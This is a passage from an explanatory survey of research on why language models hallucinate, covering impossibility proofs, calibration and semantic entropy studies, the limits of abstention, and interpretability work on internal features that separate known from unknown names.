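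The broadest claim comes from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, who argue that no computable model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design or training. They define hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the output of a "ground truth function", which assigns one correct answer to every question. Their proof uses diagonalization, a technique that the mathematician Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century:

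1. Make a numbered list of models and a numbered list of all possible questions.
2. Define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on.
3. Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question.

Suppose models are put in a numbered list, and the correct answer to each question *n* is defined as something that none of the first *n* models outputs. Every model on the list is then wrong about infinitely many questions. The list can include every model that runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), which Xu and colleagues say covers all current models.

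The proof is valid, but it has little bearing on birthdays. It constructs a set of correct answers to make every model on the list fail, and people's birthdays were not chosen that way. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities, which include recalling a date. The result is more relevant to problems that are hard to compute. For example, listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet takes time that grows exponentially with *n*, so no polynomial-time model can do it for every *n*.

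Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the proof but dispute its practical importance. A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions that almost nobody asks. Suppose someone picks a whole number at random, where 0 has a probability of one half and each later number is half as likely as the one before it. There are infinitely many numbers from 20 upward, but the chance of picking one of them is about one in a million. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training data can similarly bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. Their proof uses a program that memorizes every question and answer it sees and returns a blank for anything else. This is impractical because the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. But the proof does show that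 frequent hallucinations are due to a model's data or training method, not the limits of computation.

This agrees with the one-off formula, since the singleton rate and the minimum error rate both fall toward zero as training data come to cover every question people ask. Training data may never cover the birthdays of private people that fully, so a model would have to abstain from some of those questions to avoid errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to any it can't answer that way. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates.

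Under the formal definition of Xu and colleagues, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the ground truth is a different answer. When they discuss practical use, however, they allow a model to decline any number of questions, and say that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They maintain that a model that answers even some questions outside its training data will hallucinate in some possible world. For a calculator, that would be a world in which 3 + 8 is not 11. They also say that their theorem does not apply to models with access to outside knowledge, such as a database. No single program can answer every possible question correctly, but a program can still decline the questions it cannot answer.

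### A program with a perfect record of its gaps

None of these proofs shows that a model lacks a representation of its own ignorance. Theorem 1 concerns whether a model's probabilities can distinguish the right birthday from the wrong ones. A model could fail at that and still have something in its internal state that marks the person as unfamiliar.

The supplement by Kalai and colleagues describes a calibrated program that keeps a record of every question answered in its training data. If a question is in the record, the program gives the stored answer as often as the training text does and otherwise abstains. If the question is not in the record, it abstains at the training text's rate for that question and otherwise picks an answer at random. The program therefore distinguishes perfectly between what it has learned and what it has not, yet it hallucinates at close to the singleton rate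 because it is built to match the training text. If it abstained on every question missing from the record, it would make no errors, but it would no longer be calibrated.

Kalai and Vempala cite several studies of real models in which researchers detected hallucinations from a model's own probabilities, its internal workings or its answers to follow-up questions. They consider this evidence consistent with their theorem, because they would expect even an ideal, superintelligent model to hallucinate if its goal were predictive accuracy.

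## Whether a model's probabilities show when it is unsure

The probability a language model assigns to an answer carries some information about whether the answer is true, as researchers have found by testing models on thousands of questions. But a developer who used these probabilities to remove most of a model's false answers would also remove many of the true ones.

Extracting the information takes some care, because a model computes probabilities for tokens, not for facts.

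### Doubt about a fact and freedom of wording

A low token probability doesn't always mean that a model is unsure of its facts. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two examples. In the first, a model writes "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland" after giving "Finland" a probability of only 5%. The low probability is a useful warning here, since Vänern is in Sweden. In the second, the model writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes" after giving "lakes" a probability of 5%. The other 95% may have gone to words such as "landscapes", "cities" and "people", which would have made equally true sentences, so the low probability reflects the many ways to finish the sentence rather than doubt about Sweden's lakes.

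Epistemic uncertainty is doubt that more knowledge would remove, while aleatoric uncertainty is variation that would remain even with perfect knowledge. A program that flagged every improbable word would flag both "Finland" and "lakes".

Ahdritz and colleagues tested whether a model's internal state distinguishes uncertainty due to ignorance from uncertainty due to freedom of wording. Nobody knows the true probabilities of the next word in ordinary text, so they used a larger model's probabilities as a stand-in. They ran two of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on Wikipedia articles too new to be in the training data, and looked at places where the small model was unsure of the next token. If the large model was nearly certain there, they assumed that there was one right continuation and the small model didn't know it. If the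 large model was also unsure, they attributed the uncertainty mainly to freedom of wording.

Next, they trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal state, to predict which kind of place it was from the small model's state alone. A probe could have done fairly well just by measuring how unsure the small model was, so the researchers compared places where its uncertainty was similar. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more widely. In the main test, entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, equivalent to a choice among four to eight equally likely tokens.

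They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a random example of one kind gets a higher score than a random example of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The best simple probe reached 0.93, while a cutoff based on the small model's own entropy reached 0.54. The probe was trained only on Wikipedia text but still reached 0.79 on computer code and 0.88 on forum posts, so it had learned more than patterns specific to Wikipedia.

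The score of 0.93 comes from an easy version of the task, which left out places where the large model was only moderately sure. When the researchers included them, the probes' accuracy fell from about 85% to 75%. The method also has trouble with facts that neither model has learned. If neither knows a person's birthday, both will be unsure, and the method will wrongly count this as freedom of wording. The places where the large model was certain also included words in a quotation that it seemed to have memorized. The probe therefore detects something like "there is one right way to continue here", which is not quite the same as "I don't know this fact". Ahdritz and colleagues similarly write that models "know what is *knowable*".

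A second test by Ahdritz and colleagues needs no large model once it is set up. It puts one of the model's own guesses into the prompt, as if another document had stated it, and then repeats the unfinished sentence. A model that is unsure which country Vänern is in should tend to copy "Norway" after reading that Vänern is the largest lake in Norway, because only one country can be right. It should be less likely to repeat "landscapes" after reading that Sweden has beautiful landscapes, since many other words could complete that sentence. The method scored about 0.70 on LLaMA models but failed on Pythia models, which tended to repeat the inserted guess in both cases.

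### Answers that take a single token

One way to avoid the problem of wording is to ask questions with single-token answers. Early results on calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy, were poor. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested three models, including GPT-2, and found that their probabilities did not match how often they answered correctly.

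Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got a much better result at Anthropic with base models of up to 52 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so each answer was a single letter, such as "A" or "B". The largest models' probabilities were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt.

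Calibration got worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Even the largest model chose this option too rarely, and its accuracy fell. A model can choose among several options just by comparing them, but to reject them all it has to judge each one on its own, which is closer to what it would need to do to recognize that it has no answer.

Kadavath and colleagues then tested models on open questions. After a model proposed an answer, they showed it the question and the answer in a new prompt and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The probability of "A", which they called P(True), measured the model's confidence in the whole answer. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples it was reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers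 overall. Models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models. This makes sense, because a model's own mistakes are answers that it rates as likely.

They also trained models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly, and called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they collected 30 answers from the model and calculated the share that were right. They then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict that share. The table shows how well P(IK) separated questions the model usually got right from the others.

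| Task | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing short Python programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

What the model learned from trivia carried over only partly to the other tasks. Its confidence on new tasks was badly calibrated and usually too low.

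Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned which questions are hard for anyone, rather than which ones it can answer itself. To check, they compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own performance than the other's. The difference was small, so general difficulty may account for much of the score.

### What post-training does to confidence

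Most of these results are for base models, but people use models that have been through post-training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the two on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. The average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 points after.

Kadavath and colleagues had seen similar damage in a model trained on human preferences, and found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired it. With two options, for example, that change lowers a probability of 99.3% to 88% but leaves the same option ahead. Post-training had made that model overconfident, but its probabilities still held information about how likely its answers were to be right.

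A model's probabilities can greatly exaggerate its accuracy. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini gave its answer a probability of 100% on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. Rescaling the probabilities reduced GPT-4o's calibration error to less than 5 percentage points on every test. But rescaling cannot separate right answers from wrong ones if they all had a probability of exactly 100%.

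The damage also varies between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) examined medical exam answers to which the models assigned a probability of about 96%. GPT-4 was right on 93% of such answers, but the older GPT-3.5 on only 55%.

A post-trained model can even concentrate its probability on one answer when a question has no correct answer. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a Llama chat model had to pick a random number between 1 and 10. It put over 60% of its probability on 5, which reflected a habit of picking 5 rather than confidence in a fact. A chatbot that habitually guesses the same birthday could look equally sure of that date.

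Chatbots can also state their confidence in words, but these statements are themselves generated text and need not match the model's probabilities. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a model that has read that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can repeat the figure correctly. But when it simulates tosses of the coin, its probabilities for heads and tails do not match that figure.

When models state how confident they are, the figure is often too high. The data company Scale AI tested OpenAI's models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. The o1 model, from December 2024, was right 8% of the time and stated an average confidence of 93%. The later o3 model was right 20% of the time and stated an average confidence of 55%. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found that newer commercial models were still overconfident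 on average. They were most overconfident on hard questions and were underconfident on the easiest ones.

### Counting meanings instead of words

Most questions have no lettered options, and a model can give the same answer in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" share one meaning, but a program that looks only at the text counts them as three answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by measuring uncertainty over meanings. Their method has three steps:

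1. Ask the model the same question ten times at temperature 1.
2. Group answers that mean the same thing. Two answers go in one group if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

The formula for the last step is:

SE(*x*) = −Σ *P*(*c* | *x*) ln *P*(*c* | *x*)

Here *x* is the question, *c* is a meaning, and the sum runs over all the meanings found. *P*(*c* | *x*) is the total probability of the answers with that meaning. If the token probabilities are not available, the share of the ten answers in each group works about as well.

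Suppose a model gives ten answers about Adam Kalai's birthday. Four are 3 July, three are 15 June and three are 1 January. The shares are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the semantic entropy is:

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.36 ≈ 1.09

The entropy is measured in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. If all ten answers gave the same date, however they worded it, the entropy would be 0. If they gave ten different dates, it would be about 2.30, the highest value possible with ten answers.

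Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six chat models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and simple mathematics. Averaged over the 30 combinations, it predicted which answers were wrong with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the wording and 0.70 for P(True). Much of the useful information was therefore still present in the models' probabilities after post-training, but differences in wording hid it.

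The method can group answers wrongly. The researchers asked a Llama model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The method put them in different groups and so flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

A more serious limitation is that the method can't detect errors the model makes consistently. If a model has learned the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains, it may repeat the myth in all ten answers, which gives an entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is meant for "confabulations", wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. The three birthdays DeepSeek gave fit this description well.

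Farquhar and colleagues suggest that models are better at knowing what they don't know than earlier work had shown, but "they just don't know they know what they don't know". The first half of this claim goes a little beyond the evidence. The researchers collected the ten answers and a second model compared them, so the calculation took place outside the model under test. The result shows that the model's probabilities contain information about its errors, but not that the model uses this information when it answers.

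### Why base models are calibrated over meanings

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that a base model's confidence in the meaning of its answers is usually accurate. There is no obvious reason to expect this, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting tokens. They asked each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They then checked whether that group's answer was right.

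More than 650 experiments tested models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or in a full sentence. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. They knew much less, but their answers also varied more.

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument that *δ* is small in base models, but it applies to the meanings of answers and to every level of confidence. Suppose a model is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of its most likely answer until its confidence was 60% would reduce its average training loss by about 0.02 nats per answer, and the model should learn such an easy improvement during pretraining.

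However, the model can make this improvement only if it has some estimate of its own confidence before it starts to answer. It chooses the first token before writing the rest, so it needs to estimate how likely its full answer is to mean Paris, though not whether Paris is correct.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems by training small additions to five Qwen base models to predict the spread of a model's answers from the question alone. Where this prediction was easy to learn, the model was usually well calibrated. This is indirect evidence against the claim that nothing inside a model indicates that it lacks an answer, which studies of internal features and circuits test more directly. The full explanation is still a conjecture, since the researchers proved only one of its three steps completely.

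The theory also predicts that calibration should fail in some cases, such as when a model writes out its reasoning first, because it often can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem. On school mathematics problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many attempts ended in other answers.

Calibration can also suffer when post-training rewards good answers instead of training the model to predict text. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. The third version, which had also been trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, a method called direct preference optimization, was clearly overconfident. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025)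 also found poor calibration after this kind of training, and showed that further training can improve it.

### Calibration and discrimination

Good calibration is not enough to remove false answers. A weather forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to tell individual cases apart. Yona and colleagues argue that models have the same problem to a lesser degree, and that researchers have paid too much attention to calibration.

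The table compares four imaginary models, all perfectly calibrated. Each answers 100 questions, getting 75 right and 25 wrong. The last column shows how many correct answers each model would lose if it withheld its least confident answers, breaking ties at random, until only five wrong answers remained.

| Confidence in its answers | AUROC | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| 75% for all 100 | 0.50 | 80% |
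| 90% for 50, and 60% for 50 | 0.70 | 40% |
| 100% for 50, and 50% for 50 | 0.83 | 27% |
| 100% for 75, and 0% for 25 | 1.00 | 0% |

Published results for real models mostly fall between the second and third rows. Yona and colleagues reviewed studies of factual question answering and found that AUROC usually lies between 0.70 and 0.85. They cite the average of 0.79 for semantic entropy and a best score of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions. GPT-4o mini scored between 0.68 and 0.72 on biographies, which contain many obscure facts.

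They then used a more realistic simulation to estimate how many correct answers would be lost through abstention. It contained 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with confidence scores that resembled the results of Nakkiran and colleagues. The scores were almost perfectly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, that share would be about 28%. It would fall below 5% only with an AUROC of at least 0.95, which Yona and colleagues say no current method reaches on questions that depend on factual knowledge.

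Even these figures make abstention look better than it is, because the 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Out of 100 questions, the simulated model with an AUROC of 0.71 would answer 36 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and would decline the other 59. About 12% of its answers would still be wrong. With the same simulated scores, lowering that share to 5% would mean discarding about 97% of the correct answers, although this figure depends heavily on the assumed distribution of scores near the top of the range.

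Training can improve a model's calibration. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for giving consistent answers when it is right and varied answers when it is wrong. Across four sets of open-ended questions, this reduced average calibration error by up to 57% and raised average AUROC by up to 12%.

A developer can therefore use a model's probabilities to make it more accurate, but not to remove most of its errors without also losing many correct answers. This can be true even when the probabilities show exactly which answers are guesses. In the third row of the table, the model has learned 50 answers and chooses between two equally likely candidates for each of the other 50. Its confidence identifies every guess, but its AUROC is only 0.83, because half of the guesses are right and identifying an answer as a guess doesn't show whether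 it is right. With birthdays, a random guess is right only about once in 365 attempts, so a model whose probabilities identified its guesses could decline them all and lose almost no correct answers.

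## Signals inside the model that separate known from unknown

Researchers have found features in several language models that activate when a question names something the model has no facts about. Strengthening such a feature makes a model decline questions it could have answered, and removing it makes the model answer many questions it would otherwise decline. At least for those models, this refutes the claim that language models have no internal signal that an answer is missing. It is less clear what the features detect, because a model can recognize a name without having the particular fact the user wants.

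### How researchers find a feature and test it

At each layer of the network, a model's internal state for a token is a list of numbers, usually a few thousand long. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each one plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites the list as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

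Here *x* is the internal state, each *d* is a direction, each *a* is that direction's strength in this state, and *b* is a constant. Training penalizes the autoencoder for inaccurate sums and for using many directions, so it has to describe each state with only a few. Many of the resulting directions, called features, correspond to concepts a person can name. Researchers work out what a feature represents only after training, by looking at the passages where it is active.

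A feature that is active on unknown names might still have no effect on the answer, just as a falling barometer comes before a storm without causing it. Researchers test for an effect by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the internal state while the model runs:

*x*(new) = *x* + *α* × *d*

A positive *α* strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. The later layers use the changed state. If this changes the answers in the expected way, and unrelated directions of the same size don't, the feature probably influences the answer.

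### Features for known and unknown names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) applied this method to two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and had the models complete statements about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, counted it as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and discarded the names in between.

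They then gave each feature a separation score. For an unknown-name feature, this is the share of unknown names that activate it minus the share of known names that do. A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.8. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types to avoid features that worked only for films or only for songs. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. The table gives examples of names that activated the top two features in Gemma 2 2B.

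| Activated the known-name feature | Activated the unknown-name feature |
|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Michael Joordan |
| LeBron James | Wilson Brown |
| San Francisco | Anthon |
| *12 Angry Men* | *20 Angry Men* |
| "Yellow Submarine" | "Turquoise Submarine" |

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were active more often on these titles and the known-name features less often, so the features also work on names the researchers had not used to find them.

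For the steering test, the researchers put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The unmodified model declined to answer some of them. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline nearly all of them, for all four types of name. When the researchers edited the model's weights so that no part of the network could write to that feature, the model declined far fewer questions. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model hallucinate. For example, the model made up an answer to a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player, which the unmodified model had declined.

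The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also required strong steering, with an added direction about twice as large as the internal state. Steering at that strength shows that the feature can control refusal, but not that it has as much influence when the model runs normally.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features control refusal in the chat model. Pretraining must therefore have produced some distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names before anyone trained the model to decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that post-training then used this distinction. The early appearance of this distinction supports the earlier suggestion that a model could develop such a signal by learning to predict text, without anyone intending it.

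### The effect on fetching facts

Ferrando and colleagues also looked at how the features affect recall. Gemma 2 moves information between tokens through components called attention heads. When it completes a statement about a film, early heads collect information from the whole title at its last token. Later heads read that token, extract the fact needed to complete the statement, and move it to the end of the text, where the model predicts the next word.

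These later heads attended much more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even when the name was known, and strengthening the known-name feature increased it. The unknown-name feature therefore seems to interfere with recall as well as encourage refusal. This is also evidence against the claim that a model handles known and unknown questions by the same process, since the same heads respond differently in the two cases.

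The signal had much less effect when the researchers asked the model directly whether it knew a name. Gemma 2 2B had to answer yes or no to "Are you sure you know the movie…?", and it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names. Steering with the two features changed this only slightly.

### A refusal that is on by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe in detail the circuit, mentioned earlier, that leads Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) to decline questions about unfamiliar names. They built a more readable stand-in for the model, with 30 million features, and used it to trace which features activated or suppressed others on a given prompt. They then tested these interactions by changing the features in Claude itself.

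When they gave Claude the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without presenting it as a conversation, it continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, Claude apologized and said it could find no definitive record of him. The researchers explain the difference as follows:

1. Any question in the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the reply toward an apology.
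2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress both of the other groups.
4. With the refusal suppressed, Claude answers "Basketball".

When the question is about Batkin, the word "sport" still activates features that push Claude to name a sport, but nothing suppresses the refusal, so Claude apologizes instead. On this account, Claude declines by default and does not need to detect that a fact is missing. But its internal state still differs between the two questions, and that difference changes the answer.

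The table lists the main interventions, including two on a question about academic papers.

| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Strengthen "known answer" | Claude names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Weaken "known answer" | Claude sometimes replies "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
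| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Strengthen "unknown name" | Claude does not decline |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Strengthen "known answer" | Claude hallucinates instead of declining |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weaken "known answer" and "known entity" | Claude eventually declines |

Strengthening "unknown name" did not produce a refusal about Jordan, which did not fit the proposed mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues also had to change features by large amounts compared with the features' normal activity. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

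The researchers also say that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from those successes. The study therefore shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku has such a mechanism and that it affects the answers to these questions, but not how often the mechanism determines whether Claude answers.

### Recognizing a name without having the fact

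The question about Karpathy shows how this mechanism can allow a hallucination. When asked for one of his papers, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it declined to answer. Karpathy's name activated several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features, though less strongly than Jordan's did, and these features suppressed the refusal.

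Anthropic writes in its summary that such misfires can occur when Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. The Karpathy example is a little different because Claude's guess fits his field, so it had some information about him but not the fact the question asked for. Something similar could explain the invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, since he is a published researcher whose name the chatbots may have recognized. That is only a guess, because their internal states were not examined.

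A signal about individual facts would be more useful here than one about names, because a model can know some facts about a subject and get others wrong. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) looked for such a signal in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, using the same four types of subject but with football players in place of basketball players. For 1,865 of the 3,669 names, Gemma 2 2B could recall at least one fact but got at least one other wrong. They trained probes on the model's internal state at the end of statements such as "The director of the movie Inception is", before it had produced an answer.

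On statements held out from training, the probes had an AUROC of about 0.90 for both Gemma 2 models and between 0.84 and 0.86 for three Pythia models with 1.4 billion to 12 billion parameters. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, scored 0.55, close to chance. Pythia models have had only pretraining, so the signal doesn't depend on anyone teaching a model to decline. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the signal was absent before training and appeared early in training.

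Placing an unrelated sentence about a cat before the statement lowered the probes' accuracy on Gemma 2 2B only from 82% to 79%. But accuracy fell to 65% when the prompt began with other facts about the same film or person, perhaps because the probes partly measure how familiar a name is, and repeating a name makes it look familiar.

These scores are probably higher than they would be for actual right and wrong answers. A fact counted as known if most of the tokens in the right answer were among the model's 500 most likely. A model that ranked the right name 400th would meet that standard but almost always give a wrong answer. A fact counted as "forgotten" if most of the tokens were in the least likely 30% of the vocabulary, and the researchers left out the cases in between. Tamoyan and colleagues did not use steering, and they say it is unclear which parts of a model produce or use the signal.

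Ferrando and colleagues compared right and wrong answers from an older Gemma chat model, excluding questions it declined to answer. Their best feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73 before the model began to answer, which is within the usual range for methods based on a model's probabilities. In ordinary text, the feature is active on passages about undisclosed or undecided information, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". The model may therefore use the same feature for information that people lack and for facts it is about to get wrong.

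### Judging an answer and recalling it

If a model judged whether it could answer by checking what it had stored, its judgement should improve or at least keep up as it learned more. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, found that this often does not happen. In psychology, a feeling of knowing is a person's sense of being able to recall something. The researchers use the term for a model's answer to "Can you answer this question correctly?" and measure it by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No":

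*J* = *P*(yes) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no))

They first located this judgement by causal tracing. They scrambled the part of the internal state that represents a question's subject, restored the original state at one layer at a time, and checked whether the yes-or-no judgement recovered. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the signal was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the network. Earlier research had located factual recall about one-third of the way through.

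Fu and colleagues take this to mean that the judgement is a separate step that follows recall and depends on it. The comparison is inexact because the earlier research used different models. The late signal also appeared at the tokens after the question, just before the model answered "Yes" or "No", and in the examples they examined it appeared whether the judgement was right or wrong. Some of it may therefore come from preparing the reply rather than from judging whether the answer is available.

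Next, the researchers trained seven models on trivia answers and tested them on other trivia questions. The table shows each model's accuracy and how well its judgement separated the questions it could answer from those it could not. The last column comes from models trained first on trivia and then to judge whether they could answer.

| Model | Accuracy before and after trivia training | AUROC before | AUROC after trivia training | AUROC after both kinds of training |
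|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 74% → 76% | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Accuracy rose in all seven models, but judgement got worse in six. The two smallest models were already near chance, and most of the other declines were small enough that another training run might give a different result. The 3-billion-parameter model's decline is much harder to explain that way. The models were tested on different questions from the ones they had been taught, so part of the gain in accuracy may come from practice at answering trivia rather than new knowledge.

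A separate experiment on Qwen2.5-7B avoids that last problem by also testing the model on the questions used in training. Accuracy on those questions rose from 68% to 87%, but the AUROC of the model's judgement of which ones it could answer fell from 0.70 to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

These results suggest that a model learns to judge its knowledge from cues that were reliable when it learned them, and that changing its knowledge can make those cues less reliable. The last column of the table shows that developers can repair this judgement with further training. Even the two small models that started near chance improved a good deal.

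### Other explanations of the signals

A probe can score well by picking up features of the question rather than the model's knowledge. For example, if a question mentions a very recent year, a program can predict from the text alone that a chatbot will decline to answer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) measured the size of this effect by comparing probes with classifiers given only information about the question, such as its wording and topic.

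Kazei used 784 questions and three models with 1.7 billion to 3 billion parameters. The probe predicted whether a model would decline or give a wrong answer more accurately than the best of these classifiers did, by 16.3 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and 7.4 points in Qwen3-1.7B. In Llama 3.2 3B the advantage was only 2.2 points, which could be chance. The pattern was nearly reversed for predicting whether an answer would be correct. There, the probe added 3 points or less for Qwen on these questions, but more than 20 points for Llama on two other sets.

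Internal states therefore contain information that the question alone does not provide, but the amount varies greatly between models and tasks. Tamoyan and colleagues compared their probes only with a random baseline, so the wording of the statements may account for some of the probes' AUROC of 0.90.

Kazei also concludes that steering the Qwen model toward or away from refusal changes how its replies begin, not the knowledge behind them. Pushing the model's internal state toward refusal made it open its replies to most questions with a typical refusal phrase, often one starting with "As". Only about a third of these replies became complete refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Kazei got the same share by forcing the opening word without changing the internal state. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers unchanged.

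Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals by searching replies for common refusal phrases. They may therefore have counted replies that opened with such a phrase and then answered anyway, which may affect their results. But their evidence that the features respond to unfamiliar names, and change the attention those names receive, does not depend on this count.

The Qwen model's refusals also seemed largely unrelated to gaps in its knowledge. All 147 were responses to questions about the period after its training data ended. It never declined a question about obscure earlier facts, although it got two-thirds of those questions wrong.

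Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, limited the effect of wording by using pairs of questions that differed only in a name. One pair was about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, which doesn't exist. They averaged the difference in Qwen3-4B's internal state across 64 such pairs. Adding this average difference in the middle layers made the model decline to answer new questions more often, subtracting it had the opposite effect, and random directions had no effect.

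They built similar directions from ambiguous questions and from harmful requests, and each direction also affected refusals of the other kinds. Steering therefore partly changes a general tendency to decline, so a refusal it produces is not always a response to missing knowledge. There is still evidence for a signal about unknown names, since the pairs differed only in the name.

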